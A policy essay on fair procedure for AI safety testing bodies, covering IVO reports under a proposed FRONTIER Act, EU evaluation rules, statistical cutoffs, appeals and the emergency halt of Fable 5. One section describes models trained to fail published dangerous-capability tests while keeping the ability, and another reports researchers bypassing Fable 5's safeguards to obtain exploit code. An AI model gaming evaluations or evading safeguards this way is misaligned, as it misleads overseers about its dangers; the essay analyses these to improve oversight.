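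A developer may have no constitutional protection against a published adverse finding. The three factors apply only when the government threatens someone's liberty or property, and in *Paul v. Davis* (1976) the Supreme Court held that damage to reputation alone deprives a person of neither. Police had sent shopkeepers a flyer that named and pictured a man as an active shoplifter. A developer could likewise be unprotected against a finding that leaves it free to sell its model, but it should be protected if the finding triggers a legal ban.

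The charter should give the developer a chance to answer in either case, because news of a failed safety test can drive away customers, many of whom will never see a correction. Waiting two weeks for a reply does the public little harm if the model isn't out yet, and printing the reply beside the finding takes almost no effort. A hearing would usually be excessive, because the developer can make its case to the public itself.

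### Duties that come from a statute

Courts generally apply the Constitution's limits only to the government, not to private organizations. FINRA is private, as the district court held in *Alpine*, so its members rely mainly on the statute that governs it. *§ 78o–3* of the U.S. Code requires FINRA's rules to provide "a fair procedure" for disciplining members and rejecting applicants.

In a disciplinary case, the same section requires FINRA to bring specific charges, notify the member, let it defend itself, and keep a record. If FINRA imposes a penalty, it must state what the member did, which rule this broke, and why the penalty is justified.

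These duties cover discipline, membership and access to services. A drafter could copy them almost word for word, but they may not cover a failed test, which is the most important case. A developer whose model failed might then not get the fair procedure that a developer accused of withholding records would get. An AI statute should therefore name test findings and certificates explicitly. If a body has no statute, as with SAFA, its members would have only the procedural rights in their contract, so the membership agreement needs to include these rights from the start.

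### The FRONTIER Act's cycle

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the IVO would issue a report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to respond, and the IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion on the response. Within 30 days of receiving the IVO's report, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security its own report, with the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report.

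The cycle is quick and produces a written record, but it has no draft stage. The IVO would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so a factual error would reach the government before the developer could correct it. The 14-day response also covers only corrective actions. A developer could add that a finding was wrong, but the bill does not require anyone to consider the objection, and the IVO that wrote the report would judge the response.

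The licensing rules make false alarms more likely. An IVO would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The bill has no matching penalty for reporting a weakness that does not exist. A cautious IVO would therefore list everything that could conceivably go wrong.

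Sending the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time prevents the developer from privately persuading the IVO to soften it. Congress could keep this advantage by having the IVO send both of them a draft first. The developer would have a few days to correct factual errors, and the Under Secretary could compare the draft with the final version. The IVO would skip this step if it suspected an imminent catastrophe.

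### Whether developers can tell what will pass

A developer also needs to know what the IVO is looking for. The bill's standard weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. It defines the harm fairly precisely, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. But it sets no maximum probability for such an incident and does not define a benefit.

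For example, suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits a year but might help someone carry out an attack that kills 100,000 people. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, the attack would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of an attack each year is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes, but if it is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. No current test can reliably distinguish these two probabilities, so two careful IVOs could reach opposite conclusions. An equally dangerous but more popular model, with $20 billion in annual benefits, would pass at either probability.

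So a developer cannot tell from the standard in advance what will pass. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for assessments could help, and so could the licensing process. To get a license, an IVO would have to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it planned to use, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. However, the bill does not require an IVO to publish its plan, and two licensed IVOs could use different limits, so developers could choose the IVO with the looser limits.

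Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the bill's lack of technical detail, arguing that capabilities and best practices will change. King is right that limits written into a statute would soon be out of date, but each IVO could instead publish and update them in a dated document, with the Under Secretary's approval. Developers would then know which rules applied to them without Congress having to amend the law.

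### The European Commission's procedure

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. When it uses these powers, the Commission must follow the procedure in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which is already in force.

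When the Commission orders a developer to give access to a model, it must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it can be as deep as what the developer's own employees have and can include the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the test. The developer can object to an expert, but its reasons must "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not qualify.

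Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, can ask for more time, and may write up to 50 pages, not counting evidence annexes. Unlike the response under the FRONTIER Act, this reply can dispute the findings themselves.

Once it has the preliminary findings, the developer can also ask to see the Commission's file. It receives every document that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see most of the file without redactions, but they cannot tell the developer what they read. This protects a rival whose data the Commission used for comparison. But the developer's own engineers, who are the most likely to spot a technical error, may see only the redacted version.

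The internal documents of the Commission and its scientific panel also stay closed, so a developer might never learn that the panel's experts had disagreed about its result. A testing body should disclose such disagreements in its finding, because they are part of the uncertainty.

These rights begin only with the preliminary findings that come before a fine, and the regulation gives the developer no separate right to answer the results of an evaluation. The Commission both investigates and decides the case, so a neutral judge hears it only if the developer goes to court. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, objected in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) that the draft of this power gave developers no right to be heard, but the final regulation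 kept the power.

Nobody can yet say how well the procedure works. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A drafter can borrow the regulation's text but so far has little experience to learn from.

### When the result is uncertain

Good procedure does not settle what to do when an honestly run test gives an unclear result. Suppose a standard allows a model to break into a copy of a hospital's network in no more than 10% of attempts, and testers find that it succeeds in 12 of 100 trials.

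The 95% interval, a standard range of true success rates compatible with a result, runs from about 7% to 20%, so the model could be well under the limit or at twice the limit. If its true rate were exactly 10%, about 30% of such tests would still produce 12 or more successes by chance.

A body that has no rule for this situation will have to invent one after it knows whose model is at stake. It could instead choose in advance from at least three rules. The second and third rules in the table allow at most a 5% chance of a wrong decision about a model exactly at the limit.

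| Who bears the doubt | Successes in 100 trials that fail the model | How the rule goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the raw count decides | 11 or more | A model with a true rate of exactly 10% fails about 42% of the time |
| The testing body, which must show that the rate is above 10% | 16 or more | A model with a true rate of 15% passes about 57% of the time |
| The developer, which must show that the rate is below 10% | 5 or more | A model with a true rate of 5% fails about 56% of the time |

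The model with 12 successes passes under the second rule and fails under the other two. More trials would make the choice of rule matter less. With 1,000 trials, the second and third rules would give different results only between 85 and 116 successes, and a model that succeeded 120 times would fail under all three.

The body has to fix the number of trials beforehand, because testers who keep checking the count can stop when they like the answer. Checking five times during a test, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, raises the overall chance to about 14%. A two-stage rule would save time without this problem. The body could run 100 trials, accept a clear pass or fail, and run 1,000 more if the result fell in between. It would set slightly stricter cutoffs to allow for the second look. The model in the invented case would go to the second stage.

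The standard also has to define a trial, because all of these calculations assume that trials are independent. If the testers tried each of ten networks ten times, the model might have broken into one network every time, another twice, and the other eight never. That is still 12 successes in 100, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would do against an eleventh network. If an attacker could realistically make repeated attempts, 10% per attempt is also probably the wrong limit. A model that succeeds 12% of the time has about a 72% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, and even a model at the 10% limit has about a 65% chance.

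Some doubt may remain after the second stage, and the charter has to specify who bears it. Courts usually require stronger proof when the person before them has more to lose. A US state, for example, needs clear and convincing evidence before it can end someone's parental rights. In AI testing, this approach would overlook the people a dangerous model might hurt, who take no part in the proceedings.

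The burden of proof should depend on the finding's effect. If the body publishes a finding that a model exceeded the limit, it should have to show that the model did so. If the evidence falls short, it can publish the result as inconclusive. When the law requires a certificate for a model that could cause a catastrophe, any remaining doubt should count against the developer, as it does against a drug company seeking approval for a medicine, because the developer can add safeguards or ask for more trials and the public cannot. To keep this fair to small companies, the body should pay for both planned stages of testing and finish them on time.

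The FRONTIER Act does not say how sure an IVO must be before it includes a weakness in an ordinary report. If a developer contests an emergency order at a hearing, however, the Secretary of Commerce must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

### How hard the testers must try

A success rate also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out what a model can do. They can improve the prompts, supply better tools, allow more time, or train the model further on similar tasks. Suppose a second team gives the model in the invented case a better tool for scanning networks, and the model then succeeds in 21 of 100 trials. The interval is now about 14% to 30%, well above the limit. The developer will object that no ordinary user has that tool, and the testers will reply that a serious attacker would build one.

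The standard should set how hard testers try before the test begins, because neither side can win an argument about it fairly afterwards. It should describe the attacker that the test represents, such as a skilled criminal group with a certain budget, and give the testers matching tools and a set amount of staff time. It should require a minimum effort, so that a model doesn't pass just because a careless tester didn't try hard, and a maximum, so that a determined tester can't continue until something works. The developer should also have to disclose the highest score it got in its own tests, since it may know better than anyone how to get the model to show the ability being tested.

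If the testers try several setups and report only the best one, luck can again produce a failure. If ten setups each have a true rate of exactly 10%, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will reach 16 successes in 100 trials. The testers should choose the setup on practice tasks and then count successes on new ones.

### Training to the test

The main objection to publishing all this in advance is that developers will train their models to pass. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer wants a low score, so it could teach the model to refuse or fail anything that resembles the published tasks. Such training may make the model safer, which is welcome, but it is dangerous if the ability remains and an attacker can bring it back by rewording the request.

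A body can publish its criteria without publishing its test items. Similarly, learner drivers know the rules of the road but not the route the examiner will choose. The body could publish the danger it tests for, the limit, the number of trials, the scoring method and a few retired tasks, and keep the current tasks secret, as Hassabis proposes.

A test is hard to keep secret when it runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can record every task. The European Commission can therefore make a developer switch off its logging during an evaluation. The developer would need those logs to challenge the result, so the testers have to keep a complete record and show the developer the relevant parts later.

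A secret task can also be faulty. The copy of the hospital network might contain an obvious security hole that no real hospital would have. The EU's rules on access to the file suggest a solution. After an adverse draft, outside experts working for the developer could inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement. If the developer's own engineers had to see a task to answer the finding, the body would then retire it. Retiring tasks costs money because the body has to write replacements, and a developer could use up the supply by disputing everything. The body could limit inspection to the tasks that affected the result.

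The body can also run some published tasks alongside the secret ones to check whether developers are gaming the test. If earlier models did equally well on both sets, but a new model succeeds at 1% of the published tasks and 12% of the secret ones, its developer has probably trained it on the published tasks. The testers should then rely on the secret tasks and try rewording the published ones.

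## Stopping a model in an emergency

The ordinary procedure takes weeks, which is too long if someone discovers that a model already in use is dangerous. In June 2026 the US government restricted two companies' newest models without any procedure designed for such a case. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would provide one by letting the Secretary of Commerce stop a model immediately and hold a hearing afterwards. However, the model could stay offline for 45 days before a court could consider whether the evidence justified stopping it.

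### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. It also gave a few cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a Commerce Department letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so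 it turned both models off for everyone.

The letter did not explain the danger. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Trump adviser David Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit.

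Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government offered little to counter it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the model's risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing center. He also said no other department had needed to review the letter.

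The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export license. Just Security notes that Commerce had often used such letters to stop chip sales to China. Lutnick cited a statute on interim controls for emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, although the ban applied to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that either covered the case, because a person who sends a prompt to a hosted model never receives its weights. Rozenshtein found the government's theory plausible on its face, but pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because existing law did not clearly cover it.

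No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a software company, sued on June 23, saying that each day without Fable 5 reduced its chances of survival (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). It dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

The dispute ended in negotiation. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 he lifted the controls altogether. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had promised officials earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing for joint research. Some of those promises were unrelated to the reported flaw. A developer whose main product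 is offline will agree to a lot, and without written conditions for lifting an order, nobody can tell which promises were required for safety and which were made only to get the product back online.

### The request to OpenAI

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, the first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The White House used no legal power against the company. OpenAI began the release on June 26 with about 20 partners. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reported that OpenAI's executives could not explain how the White House was choosing them. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". It made significant changes at the government's request, as Claims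 Journal reported, and launched the model publicly on July 9.

A White House official insisted that no permission had been "required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). President Trump's June 2 order rules out mandatory licensing, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. OpenAI had good reason to comply, since its request came less than two weeks after Anthropic had to switch off its best models, but it had no order to appeal.

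Two House members from each party asked Lutnick in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"…* (2026), what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem first, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and what would end the ban. Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 8 of the bill addresses most of their questions, at least for future cases.

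### What the Secretary would have to find

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could act without waiting for an assessor's 72-hour referral, so an emergency order could apply to any frontier developer, even though only the very largest would have an assessor.

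The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of serious harm. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the harm is years away. A charter should define an emergency by when the harm could occur, for example as a situation where harm could plausibly happen before the ordinary procedure would finish.

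Another part of the definition is stricter, counting help with a cyber weapon only if the help is "not publicly available". If Anthropic was right that other public models could do what Fable 5 did, Lutnick would have struggled to make this finding in June. The bill should explicitly require the Secretary to test comparable models, but it currently doesn't. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, which made the order look like part of the government's wider quarrel with Anthropic.

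Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger left no time for this, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing and promptly afterwards offer the chance to fix the problem. The order would identify the model, the dangerous circumstances and the preliminary basis for acting. It would also state any correction that would remove the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. In the Fable case, a condition such as "CAISI finds that the reported technique fails in at least 99% of attempts" might have told Anthropic on the first evening what it had to build.

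Besides the written finding, a final order would need a technical assessment, but only if the Secretary had already published methods for making one. A Secretary who had not published any would therefore have less to prove. The statute should require the Secretary to publish the methods by a fixed date, and the testing body could draft them.

The order could be limited to one use or one group of customers, or it could allow access as long as specified safeguards were on. The Secretary would have to lift any part that was no longer needed. The restriction in the June letter applied only to foreigners, but it shut the models down worldwide, so the Secretary should ask the developer's engineers before signing an order whether they can carry it out as written.

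### The timeline

The table assumes that the developer waits until the last day to ask for a hearing and that the Secretary uses all the time available.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Four congressional committees must have the order and its preliminary basis |
| 10 | The developer's right to request a hearing expires |
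| 40 | The Secretary must have held the hearing and decided |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer should request the hearing immediately. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision if that date falls before day 45. If the developer files on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31, and the provisional order would lapse by day 38.

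If the developer asks for a hearing and the Secretary fails to decide by day 45, the provisional order lapses. The Secretary then cannot issue a final order, because that requires a provisional order still in effect, or a second provisional order without materially different facts. The bill thus gives the Secretary a strong reason to meet the deadline, but a dangerous model could return to use because an office was slow. The hearing officer should therefore have to send an undecided case to Congress several days before the order lapses.

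The bill sets no limit on how many times a final order can be renewed, but each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on current facts. A developer can apply at any time to have an order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. This could be the fastest way for a developer that has fixed the flaw to get the order lifted, since it could apply on day 5 and have an answer by day 19.

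### The hearing and the courts

The bill does not define the "adequate evidence" that the Secretary would need at the hearing. Federal contracting rules use the phrase for suspending a contractor and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. That is well below proof that something is more likely than not. Such a low standard makes sense in the first days of an emergency, but it is harder to defend on day 40, when both sides have had more than a month to run tests.

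The developer would receive all the information the Secretary relied on. Section 8 makes no exception for classified evidence, so a Secretary acting on intelligence would have to disclose it to the developer or defend the order without it. The developer could solve much of this problem by having lawyers and engineers with security clearances ready before an emergency.

A more basic weakness of the hearing is that the Secretary who issued the order also decides whether it was justified. A hearing officer may run the proceedings, but the Secretary chooses that officer. This lack of independence matters more when the government acts before holding a hearing, as *Mathews* may allow in an emergency.

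A developer could bring an ordinary challenge only after a final order, in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it, and the judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Courts could hear constitutional objections to section 8 or the Secretary's authority before a final order. It is less clear that this exception would help a developer that complained only of unfair treatment by the Secretary.

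A provisional order that lapses without a final order might therefore never get a ruling on whether the evidence supported it. If Lutnick had used section 8 against Fable 5, the dispute would have ended on day 18, and no court could have examined his evidence. The public might not have seen that evidence either, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders that expire.

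Courts may also be unable to review a restriction even without a clause like this. In an earlier export case, the State Department had a policy of refusing a company's license applications, but dropped it while the company's appeal was pending. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the appeal as moot because there was no longer a live dispute. Courts sometimes make an exception and hear such cases when the action was short-lived and is likely to happen again, but section 8 would take away their power to hear the case at all.

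Congress could let a developer challenge a lapsed order within, say, 60 days. Federal courts do not rule when nothing is left at stake, so a fixed payment for an unlawful order would help keep a court from dismissing the case. The developer would not recover its lost sales, but a ruling would give the Secretary a precedent to follow in later emergencies.

### Penalties and the ban on other routes

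A developer that violates an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A developer earning more than that per day from a model, or about $3.7 billion a year, might still profit from disobeying if it faced only one fine a day. The stronger deterrents are a court injunction and, for willful violations, up to 10 years in prison.

Section 8 would be the only lawful way to restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer could go straight to court against any other attempt, even one by the President. A President might claim a constitutional power to act anyway, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), after President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

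The easier way to avoid the clause is to give a different reason. Lutnick's letter cited military intelligence and did not mention the cybersecurity flaw. A later Secretary could send the same letter, claim to be worried about foreign espionage, and argue that section 8 did not apply. The developer would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

Informal pressure is even harder to prevent. The clause covers "any action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a model, which might include the White House's request to OpenAI. But its remedy is to make the action unenforceable, which changes nothing for a request, since the company had no legal duty to comply. A company that needs the government's goodwill is also unlikely to sue over a request. The statute could at least require officials to report any such request to Congress within three days, as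 they would have to report a formal order.

### How the FAA grounds aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long had a comparable power. If it finds a safety emergency, it can suspend an airline's or manufacturer's certificate immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review the emergency finding, and the Board has five days to answer. If the Board finds no emergency, the suspension is on hold until the appeal is decided. The Board must decide the whole appeal within 60 days of its filing. When the FAA grounds an entire type of aircraft by a general order, those affected can go directly to a federal appeals court, which may suspend the order.

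The FAA has used its emergency powers both early and late. In 2013 it grounded the Boeing 787 after battery failures on two aircraft, although nobody had died. It was slower with the Boeing 737 MAX. A crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, and the FAA responded with instructions for pilots. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second crash killed 157 people on March 10, 2019. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and the European Union had done so, and the grounding lasted 20 months.

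The MAX case suggests that a regulator with ample legal power may still wait too long when a halt would hurt a major national company. The FAA had accident records, known flight hours and a tested way of estimating risk, none of which an AI regulator has yet. But the FAA's early outside check would be easy to adopt for AI. Under section 8, a panel independent of the Secretary could decide within a week whether there was an emergency, and leave for the full hearing the harder question of whether the model was safe.

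### A wrongful halt and a late one

Suppose a 45-day halt costs a developer and its customers $2 billion. Counting only money, the halt is worth it if it has more than a 2% chance of preventing a $100 billion attack, or more than a 20% chance of preventing a $10 billion one. A halt this long would lose money even if it were certain to prevent an attack that caused the bill's minimum property damage, just over $1 billion. If the cost accrues evenly, a five-day halt costs about $220 million and is worth it if it has more than about a 2.2% chance of preventing the $10 billion attack.

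These figures are invented, and real costs would not build up so evenly, because some customers would leave in the first week and never return. But they still show why a longer halt should require stronger evidence. A credible report from one qualified tester might justify stopping a model for a few days, but keeping it offline for six weeks should require a repeated test and a finding that serious harm is more likely than the developer claims. Section 8 lets the same preliminary determination support the order from day 0 to day 45.

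A wrongful halt also harms people outside the company. Legion LegalTech, for example, had built its business on a model it did not control. Mythos 5's users were defending computer networks, so shutting it down took a tool away from defenders as well as attackers. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign nationals could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

Halting a model too late can be much worse than halting it by mistake, because no later court ruling or payment can undo a biological attack. This justifies letting the Secretary act before a hearing, but not making the developer wait 40 days for one. A quick hearing reduces the harm from a mistaken order without delaying a sound one.

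### When the weights are already public

Commerce could stop Fable 5 with a letter because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can copy and run it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that open-weight models have so far not faced export restrictions because nobody can practically contain them after publication.

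An order under Section 8 would automatically cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. However, it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would probably not bind someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights and removed the safeguards, even though the order would cover their modified model.

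The order could still make the developer take down its own copy, stop hosting the model and withhold updates or tools that would make it more dangerous. This would slow some attackers, because the largest models need expensive hardware and many people use them only through a hosting service. But an independent host might keep offering the model, and copies abroad would remain. The government would do better to spend the first days warning likely targets and helping them fix the weaknesses the model can exploit.

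The time to intervene is before a developer publishes a model's weights. The bill already treats releasing weights as a possible "substantial modification", a change significant enough to require a new risk assessment. A charter should also require the developer to give notice and wait for that assessment to finish before publishing. Testers should assume that users will remove every safeguard. A doubtful result should delay publication even if it would not justify taking a hosted model offline.

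## Giving developers and outsiders an appeal

A developer that still disputes a finding after responding to the draft needs a reviewer who had no part in making that finding. If the dispute is about a test result, the reviewer should be an engineer who can repeat the test, while a dispute about what a statute means should go to a judge. The charter also has to let outsiders challenge a pass, because the developer won't appeal a result in its favor.

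### Matching the reviewer to the dispute

In the invented hospital case, a model broke into a copy of a hospital's network in 12 of 100 attempts, above the limit of 10%. If the testing body failed the model on the raw count, the developer might argue that bad luck or a fault in the copied network had made the measurement wrong. The logs may show a fault, but only new trials can test for bad luck, so this dispute should go to a second evaluator.

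The developer might instead accept the count but argue that the testers misapplied the standard, for example by giving the model tools that the attacker described in the standard would not have. More trials with the same tools would repeat the mistake, so two or three people from outside the body, including an engineer and a lawyer, could compare the standard with the record and decide within days.

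Or the developer might argue that the body had no power over the model, perhaps because the statute covers only models offered to the public and this one is for internal use. A court should decide that question. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, US courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

A developer may have more than one of these complaints. It should separate them in the notice of appeal, so that the second evaluator can start work while the panel reads the record. Where the law requires a certificate, the evaluator and the panel would both report to the public authority, which would make a fresh decision.

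### FINRA's route

A FINRA disciplinary case can go through four stages. A hearing officer employed by FINRA and two panelists from the industry hear it first, according to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*. The case can then go to the National Adjudicatory Council, which is FINRA's internal appeal body, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.

| Stage | How it reviews the case | Time limit for appealing to it | How long it takes |
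|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing panel | Hears the evidence and decides first | None | Varies |
| National Adjudicatory Council | Checks the law, the evidence and the penalty | 25 days | About two years in one contested case and three in another |
| SEC | Decides afresh | 30 days | A median of 404 days in the latest half-year |
| Federal appeals court | Accepts the SEC's facts if substantial evidence supports them | 60 days | Often around a year |

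The Council can increase a penalty on appeal. *FINRA NAC Fines and Suspends Rep For Paying Commissions* (Singer, 2023) describes a broker who appealed a $2,000 fine and a suspension of 10 business days. The Council raised them to $5,000 and 30 calendar days. This risk discourages hopeless appeals, but it may also discourage good ones.

The SEC is the most important check because it is public and decides cases *de novo*, meaning without deferring to FINRA. López-Bermúdez argues in *Between Contract and Command* that *de novo* review, by the SEC or a court, is needed most when FINRA expels a firm or enforces federal law against non-members. The SEC's review can be thorough. In 2018 the Council upheld a $1.5 million fine on one firm and a lifetime ban for a man named Hurry, but the SEC's commissioners found 5–0 that the Council had applied legal standards incorrectly and failed to "clearly explain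 the bases for its conclusions", as The Wealth Advisor reported.

The SEC is slow to decide appeals from the self-regulators it supervises. The SEC's *Report on Administrative Proceedings* (2026), which covers all of these appeals, shows that it disposed of six from October 2025 to March 2026 and had 30 left, 22 of them ready for a decision. It aims to decide within eight months of the last brief, or ten in a complex case, but none of its decisions in that half-year met the target. A year earlier, the median appeal had taken 1,194 days. That median comes from only a handful of cases, but some appeals have taken far longer. Lek Securities, fined $575,000 in 2012, argues that the SEC's decade-long delay violated due process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lek Securities Challenges Half-Million NYSE Fine, SEC Review* (2025).

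Court review gives a losing party limited help. In *Wilfredo Felix v. SEC*, the D.C. Circuit treated the SEC's findings of fact as conclusive because substantial evidence supported them. Courts can still send a penalty back to the agency. In a 2007 opinion on FindLaw, the same court told the SEC to reconsider whether the sanctions against PAZ Securities and its president were "excessive or oppressive". The SEC imposed the same sanctions with fuller reasons, and the court accepted them in 2009.

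A testing body should copy the SEC's fresh review but use fewer stages. Brokers can tolerate a long appeal partly because most penalties don't take effect until it ends. If a developer had to wait 404 days to win permission to release a model, the model would probably be obsolete by then.

### How drug regulators reconsider

Drug regulators handle scientific disputes faster. A company that disagrees with a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decision can appeal through formal dispute resolution to the official one level above whoever signed it, and then continue up to the head of the drug center. The FDA aims to answer each appeal within 30 days. The official hearing the appeal can consult outside experts but considers only the evidence the original reviewers had, so a company with new data has to return to those reviewers.

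The European Medicines Agency (EMA) changes who leads the review when a company challenges a negative opinion on a new drug. A committee of national experts gives the EMA's opinion, and one or two of its members, called rapporteurs, lead the assessment. If the opinion is negative, the company has 15 days to request a re-examination and 60 days from receiving the opinion to explain its grounds. New rapporteurs then take over, and the committee has 60 days to reach a final opinion. As at the FDA, the company can't add new data.

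In July 2024 the committee recommended against lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug that can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. After a re-examination, it recommended the drug that November, but only for patients without two copies of a gene variant that raises this risk. The appeal led to a narrower approval than the company had first sought. An AI testing body should also be able to grant a narrower approval on appeal, such as approving a model for verified security firms but not for the public.

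The FDA's process is quicker than the EMA's, but each appeal goes to the decision-makers' boss, who may be reluctant to embarrass them. The EMA appoints new people to lead the second review, but the same committee votes again. An AI testing body could combine the FDA's 30-day timeline with reviewers who are new to the case.

It could also go further than either by collecting new evidence. Drug regulators can't repeat a clinical trial during an appeal because it would take years, whereas testers can run hundreds of attempts on a copied network in days. The developer still shouldn't be able to substitute an improved model. An improved model needs a new test, because its passing would not show that the first finding was wrong.

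### What Article 44 requires

The EU's AI Act relies on private certifiers, called notified bodies, to check some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric ones, before sale. Article 44 requires a certifier to give reasons if it suspends, restricts or withdraws a certificate. It also requires an appeal procedure against certifiers' decisions, "including on conformity certificates issued".

Those last words appear to cover wrongly granted certificates as well as refusals. But Article 44 does not specify who can appeal, who hears the case, how long it may take, or whether the decision takes effect in the meantime. If only the company that applied can appeal, nobody is likely to challenge a certificate it wanted. The article also does not cover the Commission's evaluations of general-purpose models. A charter could allow appeals against the same broad range of decisions, but it would have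 to add the rules and coverage that Article 44 lacks.

### The second test

In the hospital case, the developer appeals the measurement. The body picks a second evaluator at random, pays it from the common fund, and has it run 400 new trials on networks the model has not seen. The model version, tools and limit stay the same. Under rules fixed before the first trial, the failure stands only if the model succeeds at least 51 times. A model with a true success rate exactly at the 10% limit would reach 51 successes less than 5% of the time.

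The model succeeds 52 times, or 13%, so its failing result stands. The 95% interval is about 10% to 17%. Its lower end is just above the limit by one common method of calculation and just below it by a more cautious one. Setting the cutoff in advance as a number of successes prevents an argument over which method to use.

The reviewer should ignore the original 100 trials when applying the cutoff. Developers appeal only after a bad result, so counting those trials would bias the appeal against them.

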